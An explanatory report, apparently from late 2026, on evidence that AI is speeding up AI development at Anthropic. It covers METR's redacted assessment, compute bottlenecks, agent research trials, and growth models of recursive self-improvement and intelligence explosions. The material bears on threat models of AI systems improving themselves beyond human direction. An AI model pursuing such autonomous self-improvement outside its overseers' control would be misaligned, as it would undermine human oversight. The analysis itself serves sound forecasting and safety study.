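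The staff estimates are weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median of 130 research employees thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, about its most capable internal model. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

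According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

Still, a twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain in progress could both be true. Suppose staff do 55% of the old process 12 times as fast, while the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process then runs about twice as fast.

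The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. On this index, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A year before the 26% figure, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The two percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

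The index shows how much writing code differs from running a project. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development three months before the company reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staff numbers, counts of code and pull requests, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

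The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Such an index has no natural unit, but its points can be related to time horizons. Naam notes that a gain of five points on Epoch's own scale has coincided with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A company that gained 15 points a year would therefore double its models' time horizon every four months, and one that gained 30 points a year would double it every two months.

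METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the confidence interval does. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it as of October 2026. This figure is a judgement, because nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI in the same months. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, the change of pace began before AI was clearly its main cause.

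Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Treating the causes of a twofold speedup as multipliers can give a similar number, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributing 2^0.2, or 1.15. If the total speedup were 1.3 or 3, AI's part would be about 1.2 or 2.4, respectively.

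This surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had a probability below 4% in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to the newsletter thezvi. Some of these forecasters have since moved their predictions much earlier, so the accuracy of the estimate matters.

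AI helped mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But the pace roughly doubled while people still directed the work, so an AI company doesn't need a fully automated researcher to get a large speed-up.

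#### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

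McCandlish acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map. He said Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of its pace of progress.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does not take payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which might have given it a reason to appear to be advancing quickly.

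Anthropic had earlier erred in the other direction, however. Its public risk report in August described AI's effect on its research as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, the central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers both versions, METR concluded that the public one understated the acceleration and that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

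### Why public models show less of a change

Epoch's index of public models shows no such doubling. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had estimated a rate of about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. If the leading companies as a group had doubled their pace in October 2025, the score should have risen by nearly twice as much.

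METR's tests can't easily settle whether AI development has sped up, because its time-horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

#### One company against the frontier

Part of the difference comes from comparing one company's models with the best model from any company. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Suppose the best models gain 15 points every year, and a company that has always been 10 points behind catches up within a year. Its own models gain 25 points that year, 1.7 times their earlier rate, although the frontier has not sped up.

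Catching up doesn't rule out AI as the cause, because a company might catch up by making better use of AI than its rivals. But Anthropic's rate may fall again now that there is no gap left to close. METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

#### The starting point

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on when the comparison starts. Epoch AI looked for changes of pace since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including its own index and METR's 50% time horizon. The best fit used separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures,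 so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

Progress appears to have accelerated since 2023, but that comparison includes the slower period before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Public progress looks fairly steady if the comparison starts in late 2024, which leaves out most of that period.

This earlier acceleration came with a new way of training models, when AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code and almost none of Anthropic's. Development can therefore speed up greatly for reasons that have little to do with who writes the code, so it is risky to credit the next acceleration to AI's share of the code just because the two coincide.

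#### Models the public has not seen

METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released by the time of METR's report. Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant rate, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

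Unreleased models probably explain only a small part of the disagreement with Epoch. If every model came out three months after its training ended, the public curve would be three months late but just as steep. Public scores hide an acceleration only if it is very recent or if the delay before release is growing. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, so much of it should already show in its released models. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, a difference well within the confidence interval. The choice of company and starting point can easily make a larger difference.

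#### Benchmarks and real research

Naam's main objection is that benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do in real work. He calculates large gaps between projected time horizons and those on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. He also finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict.

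Naam's data come from other companies, so they can't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data and for removing the most compelling evidence from METR's report. His objection overlaps with METR's own caveats. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its rate of progress on benchmarks without its models improving twice as fast at open-ended research.

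The error could also go the other way. METR notes that Anthropic's index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended.

### What else changed at the same time

The share of code written by AI rose at the same time as almost everything else that might speed up AI development. The models improved, as their results on Anthropic's training-speed test show. Engineers went from copying code out of chatbots by hand to using agents that run code and work alone for hours. Checking also improved. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A higher share of usable code may be due as much to such checks as to models writing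 better code.

AI companies also had much more money. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their combined revenue (without Google's Gemini) grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in part of 2026. He notes that more revenue means more money for compute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

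METR's result rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup at Anthropic, but AI companies also spend money on experiments, staff and data. METR saw internal figures on computing and staff numbers before it settled on 80%, so it could judge this better than anyone else outside Anthropic. It still names other influences on Anthropic's research as a reason it might be overestimating the effect of AI.

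Faster progress may also raise the share of code that AI writes, because engineers are willing to merge more of a better model's code. The two would then rise together even if the extra AI code contributed nothing to the progress.

The available data also couldn't reveal a jump at one half. If the AI-written share of Anthropic's code rose evenly from about 3% to 80% over 15 months, it went from 40% to 60% in about four months. A company releases only a few major models in that time, and an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to place a change of pace within those months. The data can't rule out a small jump at one half, but they give no particular reason to expect one.

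By May 2026, Claude was already writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, so that share had little room left to rise. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May but 1.7 in November. If those figures are roughly right, most of AI's effect on the pace of development came after Claude was already writing most of the code. Something other than the code share, such as Claude's ability to complete harder work, must then have caused the increase.

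## What limits progress when the code already works?

By mid-2026, engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Padding in the code may explain part of the gap, but a gap would also be expected if code were no longer the company's scarcest resource. A researcher with a perfect coding assistant still has to choose an experiment, find the chips to run it and work out whether the result means anything.

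### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a research team's chips are in use day and night. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, the experiment joins a longer queue, and the team gets no more results per week. But if the chips are often idle because nobody has written the next experiment, the same agent gets them running at once. The value of extra code depends on how well more labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

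Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to staff by σ%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula for research effort:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

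Here K is the computing available for research, L is the labour of people and AI together, and γ is the weight of computing. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes a simple product, K^γ × L^(1−γ).) The table shows how far research effort rises if labour grows and computing stays fixed, with equal weights for the two:

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
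| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour brings research effort close to that ceiling and a further tenfold increase adds almost nothing, so more correct code would soon stop helping.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing by the amount of arithmetic it could do, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. When they measured it by how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

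The answers differ because models grew quickly. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as we would expect if it could replace staff. But each generation of models needed more computing, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that staff could not replace those experiments.

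Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data are 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the near-zero estimate most, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate of 2.58 rests on somewhat better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if the model behind it were right. Both estimates also assume that AI did none of the research in those years, so they may not hold for a company whose research labour grows tenfold within a year or two.

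Other models assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between computing and scientists. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it at 1, then tested whether its results would hold if scientists were harder to replace.

#### Getting more from the same machines

Correct code saves computing. If programming errors spoil 20 of every 100 experiments, flawless code gives a company 25% more valid results from the same chips. Faster code helps too, as when AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But Whitfill and Wu point out that while a more efficient training program reduces the computing each experiment needs, it also lets the company train a leading model that demands more computing. If the company does so, experiments near that model's size also need more computing, and it can run no more of them than before.

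Smaller experiments could save far more computing. If a test at a thousandth of full size accurately predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed saving raises the limit on progress but doesn't remove it. Progress would keep speeding up on the same machines only if AI became steadily better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

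When Chen and colleagues trained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes, all six ended up behind the original. But Karpathy's 20 changes carried over as a group from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. Small tests can evidently replace some large experiments but not others, so the true elasticity probably lies between the two estimates and varies with the kind of research.

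### Choosing what to try

When a company can run only a limited number of experiments, its choice of which to run matters a great deal. Suppose it runs 100 experiments, 5% of the ideas behind them are good, and programming errors spoil 20 of the experiments. The company then finds four improvements on average. Flawless code would raise that to five, while doubling the share of good ideas would raise it to eight, even with the faulty code.

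*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI development as a large number of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which only people can do. In this framework, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stayed the same, the extra AI research would soon add little, because the human tasks would limit overall progress. If choosing experiments is one of those tasks, an AI model that gets better at writing code but not at choosing experiments runs into this limit.

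Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, thinks people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that a system able to improve itself would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. Today's models can't do this, he says. The experiments on self-improvement fit his view. In autoresearch and *PostTrainBench*, for example, people set the goal and decided how to measure it before the agent started.

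#### Two research projects without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects, based on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One project was to study how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was to design a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

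The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments on graphics chips. The original papers' authors had posed the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Afterwards, at least one author from each paper graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents managed all the engineering except for one bug in the scaffold, which needed a person. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

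Both papers still failed, scoring 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed and settled for something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

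The agent working on tables tried a few statistics, found none that helped, and concluded that there was nothing to find. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had the time and money for stronger tests, but it did not recognise that the ones it had run were too weak to settle the question. More accurate code would not have corrected this mistake.

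Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But stronger models have come out since, and nobody has published the same test with them.

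Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much leading AI development relies on open-ended research of this kind and how much on improving well-defined scores. The most obvious remedy for the agents' poor judgement is a researcher who looks at the results after five hours and asks for a bigger test. Their agents worked without one, but staff at an AI company can fill that role. Poor judgement is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that AI can develop its successors alone than to doubt that it can speed up the people who develop them.

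### Judging whether a result is sound

An experiment can run without errors and still lead to a wrong conclusion, for instance because the sample is too small. In a self-improving system, that conclusion influences which experiments come next. Yang told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification." He argues that if an AI can't assess whether what it has developed is any good, the self-improvement loop may stop after the first round.

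The two NeurIPS projects give this view only partial support, because the model was fairly good at finding fault. The agents could send their finished papers to another instance of the model, which saw nothing else and reviewed them as a conference referee would. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. One pointed out, as Nguyen did, that six unsuccessful statistics do not prove that no useful one exists. The agents also caught some of their own mistakes. When a new result briefly seemed to reverse the conclusion of the paper on tables, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

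The agents were much worse at acting on the criticism. The reviews listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They usually responded by adding caveats to a finding instead of changing the experiment behind it. They also relied too much on the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

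Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could bring quick progress, because developers could use its verdicts to train better researchers. They can't tell whether they have found one, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Even a fairly good reviewer would carry the same risk as an imperfect test in generate-and-test.

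Human reviewers are not very consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI can do good research. This applies to Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, which had one of three papers meet the acceptance bar at a conference workshop in 2025. More careful grading takes experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two projects. An agent that wrote a paper every hour would quickly produce more than qualified people could judge.

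AI companies can avoid part of this problem by setting goals that a program can measure, such as training speed. Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and co-founder of a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the remaining obstacles and only need refining. He compares self-improving AI today with image generation ten years ago, shortly before it improved dramatically. The comparison shows that fast progress is possible, but image generators did not have to judge whether a scientific conclusion was sound.

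### Has Anthropic run into any of these limits?

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. METR is "not confident" in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, along with other evidence.

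The finding is also narrower than it may sound, because a shortage can slow progress without preventing it. METR doesn't list research judgement separately either, even though AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Computing could matter a great deal even at a company that never runs short of it, if the company keeps buying more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this has probably happened. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

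(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both inputs double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46.

METR credits AI with about 80% of a twofold acceleration, or a factor of about 1.74. Suppose that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.74 times as productive and that the company increased research compute by the same factor. AI's labour alone would then have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.74^0.55, or about 1.36, and its share of the whole acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. This scenario remains possible because METR ruled out only training compute as the cause, and experiments use compute too.

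Tadepalli infers this growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without the internal figures that METR saw. One can also argue that AI deserves credit for the extra compute, since faster researchers made it worth buying. The dispute over credit doesn't affect Anthropic's pace of development, but it matters for whether the speed-up can sustain itself, because extra compute that a company has to buy is an outside input.

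## When would improvements keep speeding each other up?

An AI company can speed up its development by buying more computing every year, even if its improvements do little to bring about further ones. Improvement is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up with the same money, staff and chips. Suppose that one improvement makes a company's AI 10% better, and that every gain leads to a further gain k times its size. The gains then add up to 10% / (1 − k) if k is below 1, and grow without limit otherwise:

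| k | Further gains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% … | 100% |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% … | No limit |
| 1.1 | 11%, 12.1%, 13.3% … | No limit |

This is the k from Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also credits him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement".

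A k below 1 can still produce a large speed-up. If people's own work makes the AI 10 points better each year, and every point brings half a point more (k = 0.5), progress settles at 20 points a year, twice the original pace. With k = 0.9, it settles at ten times the original pace. In both cases progress then stops speeding up, and it gradually falls to zero if people stop contributing.

The twofold acceleration that METR estimates at Anthropic would fit a k of about one half, but also a k above 1 that has only just begun to have an effect. So the size of a speed-up at one moment doesn't show whether it can sustain itself. That depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much a better AI helps to find them.

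### Feedback against diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these two forces in the report on software intelligence explosions that Forethought published in 2025. They start from the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research, and they hold the hardware fixed. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

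| Doubling | If each takes 3 times as many papers | If each takes 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Progress slows down in the middle column, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling, and speeds up in the right-hand column. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months.

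The equation behind the example comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. If S is the level of the software and E is research effort, then, apart from a constant,

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0, because improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes S^(λ − β). The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1).

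This ratio is roughly the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields. The estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

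The estimate leaves out better scaffolds and entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson guessed that the true ratio was between about 1 and 4. But researchers made those past gains while computing power was growing fast, which let them run more experiments and try ideas that only work in large models. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that extends well to both sides of 1. They think an explosion is fairly likely if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes, but they don't think anyone can be confident either way.

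Even a ratio below 1 would allow fast progress for a while. If the first doubling took a month and the ratio were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would still make the software about 30 times better in under a year. With a ratio of 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The model includes how many AI researchers the chips can run, but not how intelligent those researchers are. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

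### What the hit rate changes

These equations contain no hit rate, but it is easy to add one. (The derivation that follows does not come from any of the published models.) Suppose that the number of changes the AI researchers propose is proportional to S, and that a share p of those changes really improve the software. Useful effort E is then proportional to pS, and

growth rate of S = p^λ × S^(λ − β).

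If the hit rate p is constant, it affects how fast the system improves but not whether improvement speeds up. With λ = 1 and software at the same level, a system with a hit rate of 2% improves 1/25 as fast as one with a hit rate of 50%. Both speed up if λ/β is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. So there is no threshold, at one half or any other hit rate, that a system must reach to sustain its own improvement.

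A rising hit rate does change the condition. If p grows as S^ε, the growth rate varies as S^(λ(1 + ε) − β), so progress speeds up if

λ(1 + ε) > β.

If λ = 1 and β = 1.25, then λ/β is 0.8, and progress slows down if the hit rate stays constant. For progress to speed up instead, ε must be above 0.25, which means the hit rate has to rise by at least 19% each time the software doubles, for instance from 3% to 3.6%.

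The boost ends as p approaches 1, because a hit rate can't exceed 100%. If ε is 0.5, a system that starts with a hit rate of 3% can improve its software about a thousandfold before p reaches 1, while one that starts at 50% can improve it only fourfold. After that, both slow down, since λ/β is still 0.8. A model that is usually wrong starts out much slower than one that is mostly right, but it has far more room to speed up by becoming more accurate.

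All this assumes that better software lets the system test proportionally more changes. If a shortage of chips keeps the number of tests fixed, useful effort is proportional to p alone, and progress speeds up only if λε is greater than β. Any acceleration then comes only from a rising hit rate, so it must end once p reaches 1.

The self-improvement experiments don't provide a value for ε. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, because its agents became better at changing their own code without breaking it. But a change that leaves an agent working doesn't necessarily improve it.

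### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

The model by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't require AI to do all the research. The authors are nine economists, including Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who wrote the earlier paper on compute bottlenecks. In their main calculation, improvement sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. The return to research, which is how fast the efficiency of training grows compared with research effort. It corresponds to λ/β. The authors assume that both have been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.
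2. The extra research effort that a company gets from each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index.
3. The number of points that more efficient training adds. Tripling its efficiency adds about seven.

If the return to research is 1, a company has to triple its research effort to make the next tripling of efficiency come as quickly as the last. The seven extra points must therefore triple research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model raised the company's research effort by more than 15%.

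The paper then estimates the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. In the survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had increased fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure was probably lower still, because the staff probably overestimated the gain and research also needs computing power, not just people's work.

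However, this comparison depends heavily on how fast training efficiency grows. The paper lists estimates from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times a year. At ten times a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. But at 2.5 times a year, the lowest figure listed for leading models, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Research effort as a whole may also be growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the paper, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

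The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their gain at a factor of about 12, three times the March figure. That tripling meets the 15% condition only if the models improved by no more than about seven points between March and October. At 15 points a year, close to the pace of Epoch's public index, they would have improved by about nine, and the staff's gain would have grown by about 12% per point. This estimate relies on Slack polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

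In a research note (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, who both work at METR, call the model's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for possible bottlenecks is overwhelming.

#### Growth spurts

The loop may also exceed the threshold only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, especially parts where changes are easy to check. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, training can then become at most twice as efficient. Progress can speed up while AI improves the first process, then stall unless AI also learns to improve the second. A similar limit applies if a program is already near its maximum speed. For example, if a program uses a chip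 at 50% efficiency, improving the program can at most double its speed.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might get steadily better at optimising training code, which is enough to keep the loop going, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

#### When extra computing belongs to the loop

Whether improvement counts as self-sustaining also depends on what the loop includes. If better models bring in more revenue and the company spends it on chips, the extra computing power is itself a result of the improvements. If the loop includes this spending, the additional research compute that Tadepalli attributes to AI would be part of it rather than an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include such economic feedback, which makes the threshold easier to reach. They don't calibrate the extended model, which needs estimates of five more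 quantities, and they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the one inside AI research.

### Gains that never reach the next model

In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the counterpart of k is a "recursive reproduction number",

R = χa / σ.

Here a is the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder, and χ is the fraction of that gain that remains in the next model after losses in evaluation, integration and training. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If none of the gain is lost, χ is 1, and a and σ correspond to λ and β.

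χ depends on how the hit rate changes as the number of proposals grows, not on how high the hit rate is. If a company always discards 90% of the changes its AI proposes, twice as many proposals still bring twice as many improvements, so χ is 1. χ falls below 1 if the share that gets through shrinks as the number of proposals grows, for instance because the company has too few people to review them. If doubling the number of proposals brings only 41% more improvements, χ is one half. In the hit-rate derivation, where χ equals 1 + ε, a shrinking share means that ε is negative.

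Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. The baseline, which has no feedback, reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, in 2050, 24 years after the simulation starts. He set AGI at 50% of the simulation's maximum capability and superintelligence at 80%.

| Potential gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
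|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These results show that a speed-up can achieve a lot without sustaining itself, but they are not forecasts, because no data determine the strength of the feedback or the shape of the curves. With a = 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than in the baseline. With a = 3, R rises slightly above 1 for a time, then falls below it well before AGI because further progress has become too hard, though the time gained in that period is not lost.

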